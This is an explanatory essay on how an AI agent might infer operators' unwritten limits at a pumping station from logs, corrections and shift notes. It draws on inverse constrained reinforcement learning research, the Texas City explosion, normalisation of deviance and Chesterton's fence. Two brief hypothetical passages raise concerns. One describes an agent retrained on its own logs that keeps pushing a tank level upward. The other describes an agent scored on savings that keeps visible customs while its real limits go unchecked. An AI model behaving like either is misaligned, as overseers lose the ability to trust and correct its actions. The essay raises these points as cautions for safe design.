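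Copying the operators also defeats the purpose of using an agent, since a perfect copy would run up the same electricity bill. Constraint inference is meant to recover just the operators' limits, so that the agent can look for cheaper plans within them. In simulation, constraints recovered this way can still apply after the equipment changes. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) transferred constraints learned from one agent to others with different bodies or goals.

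### Constrained decision processes

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained decision process, which has these parts:

- a set of states *s*, such as the tank level, the electricity price, the temperature and which pumps are running;
- a set of actions *a*;
- the probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), here the money saved on electricity;
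- a cost *c*(*s*, *a*), which is zero for permitted actions and positive for others; and
- a budget *ε* for the total cost.

The agent looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that maximises

E[Σ *γᵗ r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)] subject to E[Σ *γᵗ c*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)] ≤ *ε*,

where E is the average over everything that might happen and *γ* makes later amounts count for less. In ordinary constrained learning, somebody supplies the cost function *c*. In constraint inference, the agent receives the reward and the experts' records and has to work out *c*.

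If the budget is zero, the constraint is hard, and the agent may never take an action that counts against the budget. If the budget is positive, the constraint is soft. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". As a hard constraint, the rule applies to every run, but as a soft constraint it applies to the average, so some runs may use four units if others use two.

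Soft constraints suit records with noise and occasional breaches, but they can misrepresent an exception. The operators started P2 a third time during a fire. A soft constraint could accommodate that day by allowing a small average number of extra starts, but the agent might then use those starts to take advantage of cheap electricity. The operators' rule is closer to a hard constraint with an exception for emergencies.

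The cost in this formula also depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include a count of today's starts to represent a limit of two starts a day. *ILCL* (2025) instead learns constraints on whole sequences, written as logical formulas about the order and timing of events.

### Finding the constraint that best explains the records

Many later methods build on Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their starting point is a guess about how people would behave if there were no hidden constraint. People would choose more rewarding plans more often, though not always, and the probability of a plan *ξ* with total reward *R*(*ξ*) would be

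P(*ξ*) = *e*^*R*(*ξ*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of *e*^*R* over all possible plans. This is the maximum-entropy model, so called because it assumes as little as possible about people's choices beyond their tendency to seek reward.

Adding a constraint removes some plans and makes *Z* smaller, so every remaining plan becomes more probable. The best explanation is therefore the constraint that removes the most probability without removing anything the experts did. The algorithm adds that constraint, recalculates the probabilities and repeats the search.

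Suppose the station's operators can fill the tank in four ways on certain afternoons. Going through V7 saves a little electricity.

| Plan | *R* | *e*^*R* | Probability with no constraint | Probability if V7 must stay shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route from 1 p.m. | 0 | 1.00 | 23% | 33% |
| Usual route from 2 p.m. | 0 | 1.00 | 23% | 33% |
| Usual route from 3 p.m. | 0 | 1.00 | 23% | 33% |
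| Through V7 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 30% | 0% |

If the records show ten such afternoons and V7 stayed shut on all of them, the chance of that is about 2.8% (0.7¹⁰) without a limit and 100% with one. The pattern is therefore about 35 times as likely if there is a limit.

The engineer has to combine that ratio with what she believed beforehand. If she thought the odds were 9 to 1 against any limit on V7, they are now about 4 to 1 in favour, a probability of roughly 80%.

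The result depends heavily on how much reason operators had to take the action, because logs can reveal a limit only where operators had a reason to break it. Suppose V7 saved so little that an unconstrained operator would have opened it on only 1% of afternoons. Ten afternoons with V7 left closed would then favour a limit by only about 1.1 to 1, and it would take about 355 such afternoons to reach 35 to 1.

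Records often give little evidence about seasonal limits because the relevant conditions are rare. Suppose the records contain six frosty evenings with expensive electricity, and an operator with no limit to follow would have had a 30% chance of stopping the pumps on each one. If the pumps ran steadily on all six evenings, the evidence favours a limit by about 8.5 to 1. An engineer who began at 9 to 1 against a limit would end up close to even odds.

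The method can find the frost rule only if the records include the temperature. Operators rest the pumps on many summer evenings, so "never rest the pumps" contradicts the records and the algorithm rejects it. It keeps "never rest them below freezing" if freezing is among the features it can use. Even then, it would miss that Ruth goes by whether the handrail is white.

It is strict to reject any constraint that somebody broke even once. If an operator makes a third start in one day during a fire, that is enough to rule out "no more than two starts a day". Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method may then learn a less restrictive constraint. With luck, it would be "no more than two starts unless the tank is below 2.5 metres", the exception Ruth added in her correction.

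### Where the 30% comes from

The calculation requires an estimate of what operators would have done without the limit. An estimate based on the agent's own objective could be too high, because operators on a fixed salary may not care much about the electricity bill. If they rarely look at the hourly price, they would seldom have opened V7 to save money, and the true figure may be nearer 1% than 30%. The agent would then treat their indifference to the price as evidence of a rule.

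Scobee and Sastry describe a way around this for limits with a known start. They recorded people walking through an empty space to learn what a normal walk looks like. After an obstacle appeared, they could infer it from the change in people's paths. A station could do the same if its records predate the rule about V7. It would replace the guess of 30% with the share of afternoons on which operators opened the valve before the rule.

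### Learning constraints with neural networks

Scobee and Sastry's method needs a finite list of states and a model of how each action changes them. Anwar and colleagues removed both requirements by using neural networks. Their cartoon of the idea shows an agent that has to cross a river by one of two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The expert knows this and takes the upper bridge. The agent trains in a simulator that has no lion, so it has to infer from the expert's detour that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

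The method alternates between training an agent and adjusting a classifier, which is a network that rates each combination of state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted):

1. Train the agent to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding whatever the classifier currently forbids. At first this is almost nothing, so it takes the lower bridge.
2. Compare the agent's behaviour with the expert's records.
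3. Adjust the classifier so that it rates the expert's behaviour higher and the agent's behaviour lower wherever the two differ. The lower bridge becomes forbidden.
4. Repeat until the agent behaves like the expert.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the same loop as an outer part that learns to tell the two kinds of behaviour apart and an inner part that trains the agent. Anwar and colleagues also penalise the classifier for forbidding behaviour, so that it learns a small set of constraints. Without this penalty, it could fit the records perfectly by forbidding everything the expert never did.

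Gaurav and colleagues proved that an idealised version of such a loop ends with an agent that behaves exactly as the expert did, provided that only one policy earns the expert's reward. Their practical version gives up this guarantee to make the calculations easier, though it still converged in their experiments. The proof doesn't guarantee that the learned constraint is correct, because the loop reaches the expert's behaviour by making every alternative infeasible, including harmless ones.

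The loop also requires somewhere for the agent to practise. At a plant without a good simulator, the agent would have to try forbidden actions on real pumps in each round of training.

### Limits and hidden costs

Nearly all these methods assume that the experts' objective is known. They do so because many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour, as Liu and colleagues explain. Gaurav and colleagues likewise say it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both.

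At the pumping station, one operator might refuse to start a pump a third time. Another might have no such rule but count $15 of wear against each start. As long as a third start saves only $4 of electricity, neither operator makes one, and their records are identical. The records would differ on a day when a third start saved $20. The operator who counts wear would make it, for a net saving of $5, and the operator with the rule would still refuse.

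An agent that learned the rule would lose only $5 on such a day, and it would protect the pumps. The opposite error is worse. If operators avoid an action because it can burst a pipe, and the agent learns this as a cost of $15, it will take the action whenever that would save more than $15.

Records from several tasks can help identify a limit. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions* describes an extension that looks for a single constraint to explain what experts did under several rewards. If operators leave V7 shut whether they want a low bill, need to fill the tank quickly or are draining it for cleaning, a rule against opening the valve is a simpler explanation than a separate penalty for each task.

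### What an absence means

Even with a known objective, an action may be missing from the records for reasons that have nothing to do with a limit. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact treatment of actions that were not worth taking. They compare each unused action with what the expert did in the same state:

- If the unused action would have earned more, the expert must have had a reason to avoid it, so it counts as violating a constraint.
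- If it would have earned no more, they call it non-critical. The expert had no need of it, and the records give no grounds for forbidding it.

Even after this sorting, more than one constraint fits the records. Yue and colleagues recover a set of possible constraints, any of which would make the expert's behaviour optimal.

Their reasoning assumes that the expert always takes the most rewarding permitted action. Real operators may not take an action because they never considered it or were physically unable to. Scobee and Sastry count both prohibitions and physical limits as constraints. In their example, a car stays below 100 km/h because of the law and accelerates at no more than 4 m/s² because of its engine.

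For ten afternoons without V7, the possible explanations compare as follows:

| Why V7 stayed shut | Chance of ten afternoons without it | What it implies for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operators forbid opening it | 100% | Leave it shut |
| Opening it was seldom worthwhile | About 90% | Open it when it saves money |
| The valve had seized | 100% | Nothing until somebody repairs it |
| Nobody ever thought of opening it | 100% | It may be a harmless saving |
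| Opening it had a cost that the log omits | Close to 100% | It depends on whether the agent would bear that cost |

The factor of 35 compares two explanations for the shut valve, that a limit applied or that the operator had thought of opening it and was free to do so. It doesn't help distinguish a limit from an operator who had never thought of V7. Both of those explanations predict that the valve would stay shut on all ten afternoons, so the ratio between them is 1 to 1 and would remain so after a thousand such afternoons.

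The ten afternoons may also be less independent than they look. The formula multiplies the probabilities as if Ruth made a new decision each afternoon. If she decided about V7 once, 18 years ago, and never reconsidered, the record is evidence of only one decision.

An unrecorded inconvenience is just as hard to distinguish from a limit. Suppose V7 had a handwheel until last year, and opening it meant a ten-minute walk. Operators would have left it shut to avoid the walk. The valve now has a motor, so the agent can open it without anyone walking there, but the old records look exactly like those of a station where opening V7 is dangerous.

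Habits can produce false limits too. In the example with four plans, suppose the operators always have lunch at 1 p.m., so they never start filling then. Once the algorithm has closed V7, a ban on filling at 1 p.m. makes ten afternoons of records another 58 times as likely. Taken at face value, that is stronger evidence for this ban than for the limit on V7. A person would spot the mistake at once, but only if the algorithm presented its constraints in a readable form.

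Checking whether behaviour changes with the size of the saving can help separate these explanations. If operators opened V7 on the few days when it would have saved a great deal, they were weighing the saving against a drawback. If V7 stayed shut even then, a rule is more likely, though it's possible that nobody thought of opening it. Ruth can say which in a few seconds. The logs may therefore be most useful for producing a short list of tempting actions that nobody ever took, which an interviewer can then ask the operators about.

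The interviewer can also invent a tempting situation that the records lack. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that demonstrations collected without constraints in mind may reveal little about them. Its algorithm repeatedly fits a statistical model of the unknown constraint and seeks new demonstrations where they would reduce the remaining uncertainty. At the station, Ines could invent an afternoon when using V7 would save $200 and ask Ruth to plan it on paper.

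### Records in which nothing varied

Engineers had a related problem at the two cooling plants, where the old controller had left them less than a year of data, in which many settings never changed. Luo and colleagues had expected the data to be useful for training because it recorded the decisions of something like an expert.

The predictions of the model trained on this data often didn't depend on the agent's actions. The model predicted energy use from the weather, the load and other readings, and it was accurate because the actions in the data hardly varied. But the agent used the same model to choose between actions, and in those cases the model predicted the same energy use for all of them.

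The engineers found the fault, which ordinary measures of accuracy had missed, by changing one action at a time and checking whether the prediction moved as it should. For instance, running two chillers uses more energy than running one when the building needs little cooling, and less when it needs a lot. Cooling experts helped them collect a few dozen such relationships, and a model's average score on these became the main test of whether to deploy it.

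Choosing the model's inputs by hand solved part of the problem. The engineers kept 50 of 176 available readings and discarded many that let the model predict energy use without considering the actions. The model still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. One solution was to train only on data from the agent's own period in control, when it had tried many different settings. This data was more informative than the old controller's, although there was only about a tenth as much of it.

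Human operators vary their actions more than a fixed controller does, but if they all keep a limit, their records contain no examples of crossing it. The station's records can show that V7 stayed shut, but not how opening it would affect the pressure. The cooling plants' remedy of collecting more varied data is unavailable here because it would mean opening V7.

### Tests in simulation

Two papers from 2026 show how well inference works under favourable conditions. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) collected 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks from people controlling simulated robots with a keyboard. The learning algorithms received the reward but not the safety cost, which the people avoided entirely.

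SafeQIL estimates how likely each state is to belong among those in the demonstrations, without trying to write down a constraint. It stops the agent from expecting more reward in an unfamiliar state than in the most similar familiar one, so the agent has less reason to leave familiar states for a large reward.

| Task | Safety cost of a learner that ignored safety | Safety cost of SafeQIL | Safety cost of the people |
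|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal past obstacles | 49 | 34 | 0 |
| Drive in a circle inside a boundary | 392 | 29 | 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | 299 | 70 | 0 |
| Push an object with a car | 245 | 57 | 0 |

No learner was as safe as the people on any task. On the goal task, two established inference methods accumulated safety penalties of about 63, no better than the learners that ignored safety. SafeQIL was safer, but on the button and pushing tasks it sacrificed task performance for part of that safety. Its average reward on those tasks was slightly negative, whereas the people earned 14.1 and 7.5.

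SafeQIL reduced the cost most on tasks where an unconstrained learner broke the limit most often. The reduction was 92% on the circle task, where that learner broke the limit constantly, but only 30% on the goal task, where it did so far less. This is what we would expect from the arithmetic about V7, although the four tasks also differ in other ways.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, tackle the problem of having to practise forbidden actions. Their method works from safe demonstrations alone:

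1. Learn from the demonstrations how actions change the state.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, alter the expert's actions slightly at random and predict the result.
3. Keep the altered versions that would have earned more than the expert did, including an estimate of later rewards.
4. Train a neural network to treat these versions as forbidden.

The justification is that an expert doing as well as possible would have chosen the better version if it had been allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a perfect expert and a perfect model, every version that earns more than the expert's must break the constraint at some point.

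In four simulated mazes, they compared the forbidden area each method inferred with the true one. They scored each method by dividing the area where the two overlapped by the total area covered by either, so a perfect match would score 1. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that also had data from possibly unsafe behaviour. A robot planning its route with the new method's map spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% with the earlier method's map. On five simulated walking and running robots, violations fell by 35% to 97%.

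These substantial improvements depend on knowing the reward and on correctly predicting the results of small departures from the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues list both among the method's limitations. A model learned from the station's records could predict the effect of starting P2 half an hour earlier, because operators have started it at many different times. It could not predict the effect of opening V7, for the same reason that the cooling-plant model ignored its actions. An engineer's hydraulic model of the pipes might predict that effect, if the pipes behind V7 still match the drawings.

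### How far this carries over to real plants

These methods have rarely been tested on anything like the records of a working plant. Liu and colleagues name autonomous driving, robot control and sports analytics as applications. Some studies use real human behaviour, including Scobee and Sastry's recordings of people walking and the highway driving data used by Gaurav and colleagues. Drivers come close to their main limits, such as the distance they keep from other cars, many times an hour, so those limits soon show up in the records.

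*Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026) is an industrial case study and is closer to plant operation. It uses inverse optimisation, which works backwards from people's decisions to the problem they were solving, to infer the planners' objectives. But constraint inference normally takes objectives as given, and planning production is a different job from running equipment minute by minute.

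Plant records are harder to work with. Shifts may follow different rules, as Ruth and her colleague did on dry, windy nights. Liu and colleagues review methods that infer separate constraints for different agents, but these methods work only if the records show who was in charge. Sensors drift, and staff replace equipment, so ten years of data may describe several different plants. A recorded action may also be a mistake or an unsafe habit, and a learner would copy it as readily as a sound limit.

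### Traces outside the control log

Operators also leave evidence in the condition of the plant. Rohin Shah and colleagues developed this idea for household robots in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). A robot that finds an intact vase in the middle of the floor can infer that people have been walking around it, because somebody would probably have knocked it over by now if they hadn't cared. The paper's algorithm considers what people might have been doing before the robot arrived and favours the preferences that make the present state of the room likely.

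At the station, old paint across the stem of valve V7 would show that nobody had turned it for years. If the three pumps' hour meters read 20,100, 20,150 and 19,900, somebody has probably been dividing the work evenly among them. Such similar readings are evidence of deliberate practice only if careless operation would have made them differ, and they are no evidence of it if the control system rotates the pumps automatically.

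Shift notes and work orders can supply the reasons that control logs lack. The control log might show that P2 stood idle on 14 March, while the shift note reads "rough again, left off". A language model could search 20 years of notes for every mention of V7, including where operators called it "the bypass" or "the old valve". It should return the original words with their dates so Ruth can check the model's interpretation.

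Staff record events more often than they record routinely avoiding an action, and nobody logs that they didn't open valve V7 today. Written records are therefore most promising for finding limits that began with an incident. A work order from the last time somebody opened the valve might contain the forgotten reason for leaving it shut.

### When language models explain experts' decisions

A language model can also read examples of experts' work and write down the principles behind it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tested this on online maths lessons for first to fifth graders. Each example contained a short chat ending in a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply, and the reply an expert would have given.

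The researchers gave 320 of these examples to GPT-4o, by now an old model, and asked it to list the steps in the experts' thinking. They compared this list with a three-step framework that other researchers had developed from cognitive task analysis interviews with four expert tutors. They also tested steps that the model wrote without seeing any examples, and a condition with no guidance.

In the first study, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to respond to 122 mistakes it hadn't seen. It then scored its own responses from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Compared with no guidance, guidance from the interviews raised the average score by 0.47 points, and guidance from the examples raised it by 0.72.

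In the second study, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths each responded to five student mistakes. Without guidance, they scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. They scored 0.43 points below the experts with guidance from the interviews, and 0.09 points above them with guidance from the examples. Experienced human tutors rated some of the first study's answers, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the model's (a correlation of about 0.7).

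A model can sometimes extract better guidance from examples of experts' work than interviewers obtained by questioning experts. But most of the benefit was in tone. The guidance from examples included an instruction to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and the tutors' answers scored higher for caring. These answers were not significantly more useful than answers based on the interviews in either study. General teaching tips from two university websites also did about as well overall in the first study, although the answers based on them were less useful. Much of what the model extracted may therefore have been ordinary good manners rather than hidden expertise.

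The results also depended on the number of examples and the quality of the model. With only one to three examples, the results were unstable and generally below the experts' level. When the researchers repeated the first study with a much weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the interviews produced better guidance than the examples did.

Operating limits are harder to infer, because an expert tutor replies to every mistake, whereas an operator who respects a limit may leave no record of doing so. Each example in this study paired a novice's answer with an expert's answer to the same problem, and a plant could do the same. Ines could ask a newcomer, or the agent itself, to plan 50 past days from the station's records, then compare each plan with what Ruth actually did. Wherever a plan opened V7 and Ruth didn't, the pair would show a tempting action that she held back from, and a language model could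 try to explain why.

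## Telling a real limit from a superstition or an unsafe habit

Ruth may have had no good reason to leave V7 shut on days when the agent would have opened it. Operators keep some restrictions because of a real danger and others out of custom, and a few of their habits are dangerous. An agent that learns from corrections or logs can pick up all three.

### Four habits that look alike

These invented practices at the pumping station would all appear in its records as things the operators regularly do.

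| Kind of habit | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sound limit | Operators keep water moving in frost because the main is exposed under the footbridge | Keep it |
| Limit whose cause has gone | They still do this after contractors have buried that stretch of pipe | Drop it once somebody has confirmed the change |
| Superstition | They never start P3 first, because it happened to trip on two mornings when somebody did | Keep it until somebody has tested it |
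| Habit that has drifted past a written limit | On cheap nights they fill the tank to 4.7 metres and silence the alarm that sounds at 4.5 | Obey the written limit and report the habit |

The control log records flow and temperature but not pipe depth, so it looks the same before and after the contractors bury the pipe. It also can't show whether P3 tripped by coincidence or because it needs another pump running first. The overfilled tank is easier to spot, since anyone can compare the level of 4.7 with the limit of 4.5, but only if the limit is written down and the sensor works.

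Keeping a useless rule wastes money, and people may notice the waste, as they did with the overly tight constraints at the cooling plants. Copying a habit that has drifted from safe practice can be far worse than keeping a useless rule.

### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that operators were restarting a unit that included a 170-foot distillation tower. The written procedure called for filling the bottom of the tower to about 6.5 feet, the midpoint of the level sensor's range. Above about 9 feet, the sensor could not measure the level.

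The night shift filled the tower to the top of that range. The day shift then added liquid for three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the control screen showed 7.9 feet of liquid, and the reading had been falling, but the real level was 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm had failed, and the sight glass on the tower was too dirty to read. Liquid poured through the relief valves and out of a vent stack, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour.

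The Board also examined computer records of the unit's 19 start-ups over five years, the last of which ended in the accident. Operators had filled the tower beyond the sensor's range in 14 of the 18 earlier start-ups, and did so again in the last. Level and pressure both stayed within bounds in only one of the 19. The refinery investigated none of the earlier 18, and its engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of the deviations, although the data was available to managers.

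The operators filled the tower above its written limit to protect the furnace that heated the liquid. The level swung widely during start-up, and a level that fell too low could damage the furnace. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for about five. Keeping a margin against furnace wear was sensible, but the operators did not know that a high level was also dangerous.

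An agent that copied these operators would have learned to overfill the tower, because they did so in 78% of the start-ups before the accident. Constraint inference would not have helped, because Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would have discarded the written limit that the operators exceeded and perhaps inferred a rule against low levels. The logs also couldn't have shown how high the liquid rose, since the sensor's readings stopped at about 9 feet.

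BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005) found that staff had skipped steps in the procedure and used local practices to control the pressure without understanding the possible consequences. BP emphasised that following the procedure would have prevented the disaster. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board put more weight on management, which had let the procedure fall out of date and allowed operators to mark any step "not applicable". An agent that strictly followed the procedure would not have overfilled the tower, but it would have had no instructions for handling the level swings that led operators to overfill it.

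### How safe habits drift

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains in general terms how unsafe habits develop. People can vary how they do a job within three boundaries: the points at which the company fails financially, the workload becomes unacceptable, and the work becomes unsafe. Managers push for efficiency, which moves people away from the financial boundary, and people's wish to save effort moves them away from the workload boundary. Both pressures tend to move them towards the safety boundary.

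Work can become riskier without anyone deciding to take more risk. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and they keep the ones that save time or money. They may not notice that they are nearing the safety boundary, because a hazardous plant has several layers of protection, and defeating one has no visible effect as long as the others hold.

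Suppose a plant has two independent safeguards, each of which fails in one start-up in 100. An accident requires both to fail, which happens once in 10,000 start-ups. If the crew routinely bypasses one safeguard, the risk rises to one in 100. The chance of 18 start-ups without an accident is still 0.99¹⁸, or about 83%, so such a record is very weak evidence that the bypass is safe.

Rasmussen cites court reports on several disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Zeebrugge ferry, as evidence that organisations drifted towards an accident under pressure to cut costs. But investigators seldom look as closely at organisations that faced the same pressure and had no accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation of his theory that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that the pressures he describes could be enough to cause drift, but not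 how often they do.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why people inside an organisation fail to see the drift. She coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for the way departures from a norm become an accepted part of the organisation's work. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and that the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Vaughan expected to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules, but she found that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision-making process.

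The seals had been eroding for years. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes three ways in which warnings lost their force:

- **Mixed signals.** A flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem.
- **Weak signals.** Some damage occurred in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected it to happen again.
- **Routine signals.** Other damage occurred so often that it came to look like normal operation.

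Each safe return strengthened the belief that the damage was acceptable, and reviews built on the conclusions of earlier ones. NASA repeated the pattern with foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank, until a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

One check, based on Rasmussen's account, is whether a habit saves the operators money or effort. Drift probably didn't produce the rule of two pump starts a day, because that rule costs the station money. Filling the tank to 4.7 metres on cheap nights saves money, so it is the kind of habit drift would produce. This check can mislead, because the operators at Texas City overfilled the tower partly as a precaution.

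Vaughan's account suggests comparing today's practice with the original limit instead of with last year's. If the highest tank level was 4.5 metres one year, 4.6 the next and 4.7 the year after, no single increase looks alarming. An agent retrained every year on recent logs would treat each new level as normal. Once it was running the pumps itself, those logs would record its own decisions, and it could keep raising the level even if no person did.

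A practice that departs from the written rule may still be right. Rasmussen observes that workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can strike by "working-according-to-rules". The agent should therefore report the difference so that people can correct the practice or the rule, whichever is wrong. Meanwhile it should obey the written limit, or hand control back if it can't do so safely.

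Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins help much, because people adapt and use them up. He recommends making the boundary visible and letting people practise working near it. At Texas City, a level sensor that covered more of the tower would have been a first step towards making the boundary visible.

### Chesterton's fence

A written limit gives people something to compare a drifted habit with. It is harder to know what to do about a rule like the one on V7, which contradicts nothing and has no known reason. G. K. Chesterton made the classic argument for leaving such rules alone in a 1929 passage quoted in The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down*. A reformer finds a fence across a road and says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." Chesterton would refuse and send him away to think. Once the reformer can explain what the fence is for, Chesterton may let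 him destroy it.

The argument has four steps:

1. Somebody put the fence there.
2. That person had some reason to think it would benefit somebody.
3. Until we know the reason, we cannot judge whether it was a good one.
4. Therefore we should leave the fence standing until we know.

The first step is more reliable for fences than for operating habits. Nobody builds a fence by accident, but a rule against starting P3 first can grow out of two coincidences and spread as newcomers copy their colleagues. The second step may be true even if the habit doesn't help the station, because the person who benefited may only have wanted to avoid a ten-minute walk to the valve. The third step is correct about the original reason, but engineers can still work out what V7 does today from the pipes and pressures, even if they never learn who first left it shut.

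The step from the third claim to the fourth has drawn the most criticism. *Never tear down a fence until you know why it was erected*, an essay on a personal website, imagines an old lady who paints a road pink because she likes the colour and dies without telling anyone why. Nobody can discover her reason, so by Chesterton's rule the road must stay pink for ever. The essay argues that "we cannot judge the reason" does not imply "we must keep the result", and that we can reasonably weigh the advantages and disadvantages instead. A contributor to *The problem with Chesterton's fence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says that democracy and free markets exist partly to make inherited arrangements easier to dismantle.

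Econlib's *Misusing Chesterton's Fence* presents the principle more modestly, as an argument against abolishing things hastily, and this version still holds despite the objection. Under it, the station should search its old drawings and call retired colleagues before anyone opens V7, but it doesn't cover what to do if the search finds nothing.

An agent built on a language model makes it easier to appear to pass Chesterton's test without knowing why a rule exists. In a few seconds, it could produce ten plausible reasons for keeping V7 shut and an equally plausible explanation of why none of them still applies. Somebody has to check the proposed reason against a drawing, a work order or the pipe itself.

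### Trying a rule out

When the reason for a rule is lost, a small calculation can replace the search for it. Suppose a rule costs the station $2,000 a year and has a 5% chance of reflecting a real limit, in which case it prevents a single loss of $500,000.

| Choice | Expected loss | Continuing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | None | $2,000 a year |
| Drop it outright | 5% × $500,000 = $25,000 | None |
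| Suspend it in a reversible trial that caps the loss at $5,000 | 5% × $5,000 = $250 | None if the trial shows the rule is useless |

Dropping the rule outright pays only if the station would otherwise have kept it for more than 12.5 years. The trial is much better than either alternative. It has a 95% chance of saving $2,000 a year, or $1,900 a year on average. At that rate, it recovers its expected loss in about seven weeks, plus the time needed to cover staff costs.

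By the same figures, a large company with 200 unexplained rules would spend $400,000 a year protecting them all, although only about ten would be real limits. Dropping them all would risk $5 million, while testing them one at a time would risk $50,000 in total.

These figures assume that the trial always exposes a real limit. Suppose it misses one in five. There is then a 4% chance that the limit is real and the trial catches it, at a cost of $5,000, and a 1% chance that it is real and the trial misses it, which later costs $500,000. The expected loss becomes

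4% × $5,000 + 1% × $500,000 = $5,200.

This is still far less than $25,000, but the trial now takes nearly three years to pay for itself. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the limits it misses, so the station should put more effort into making the trial better at detecting real limits than into lowering the $5,000 cap.

A trial of V7 might mean opening it slightly on a mild morning while somebody watches the pressure on both sides and stands ready to close it. This limits the harm only if closing the valve undoes the effect. If V7 separates the town's water from an old contaminated pipe, opening it for even a minute may contaminate the supply, so staff should sample the water behind the valve first.

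Trials are less useful for wear margins and seasonal cautions. A week of extra pump starts would look harmless, because the damage takes about two years to appear. Resting the pumps in a frost as a trial could burst the main, which is the loss the rule prevents. The station needs measurements instead, such as an estimate of wear per start or the temperature of the exposed pipe. If people could die, comparing expected dollars is the wrong basis for the decision.

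Before the Texas City accident, operators had filled past the written level in 14 start-ups. This resembled a test of that limit, but nothing limited the potential loss, the instrument could not measure the result, and nobody was reviewing it.

### Rules that may only hold a group together

A trial of one rule measures only that rule's own effect, so it would miss any benefit that comes from people keeping rules together. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules from what it calls silly rules. One person keeping an important rule, such as a speed limit, materially benefits somebody else, while one person keeping a silly rule, such as a dress code, materially benefits nobody.

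One example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a fire, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows but used only nine, and shot most of the game with a shotgun. An AI system that learned arrow-making by watching might keep only the steps that help an arrow fly. It would then break rules that matter to the Awá, who mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers.

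Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that people can learn from silly rules whether their group still enforces its rules. In their model, some members punish violations and others don't, and nobody knows the proportion. A member gains 1 when a bystander enforces an important rule on her behalf and loses 1 when the bystander doesn't. She can watch whether others enforce silly rules without risking that loss. If 90% of interactions concern silly rules, she sees enforcement tested ten times for each time she risks a loss.

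In simulations with groups of 100, silly rules that imposed little burden made groups more likely to survive a false alarm that enforcement had fallen too low to make membership worthwhile. When enforcement really had fallen that low, the rules made groups break up sooner. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to artificial agents that learn by trial and reward.

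The benefit depends on the rules placing little burden on members. When signaling that they would punish violations reduced members' payoffs by 0.02 per interaction, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size. If 95% of interactions are silly, a punisher loses 20 × 0.02 = 0.40 for each important interaction. That interaction is worth only 0.50 to her on average, even in a group where everyone is a punisher, because she is the one who needs protection only half the time.

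In the model, everyone also knows which rules are silly. Operators often don't, and a newcomer who discovers that three rules are pointless may start to doubt the fourth. Similarly, staff at Texas City came to treat written instructions as guidance because procedures were outdated. The model also assumes that silly rules never take time away from important ones, but an operator on a busy shift may not have time to follow every rule.

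A station might still ask its agent to keep an easy custom, such as announcing each pump start over the radio, so that staff can see that it follows local rules. This gives them little evidence that it also keeps to limits when they can't check. If the agent is scored on electricity use, protecting a pump reduces its recorded savings, while making an announcement doesn't.

### How limits expire, and who may retire them

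A sound limit lasts only as long as its cause. If operators spare P2 because a bearing is worn, the limit ends when the bearing is replaced. If they distrust P3 every spring because leaves clog its intake, cleaning the intake lifts the limit until the leaves return. If they stop filling the tank early because the level sensor reads low, they no longer need to once the sensor is recalibrated.

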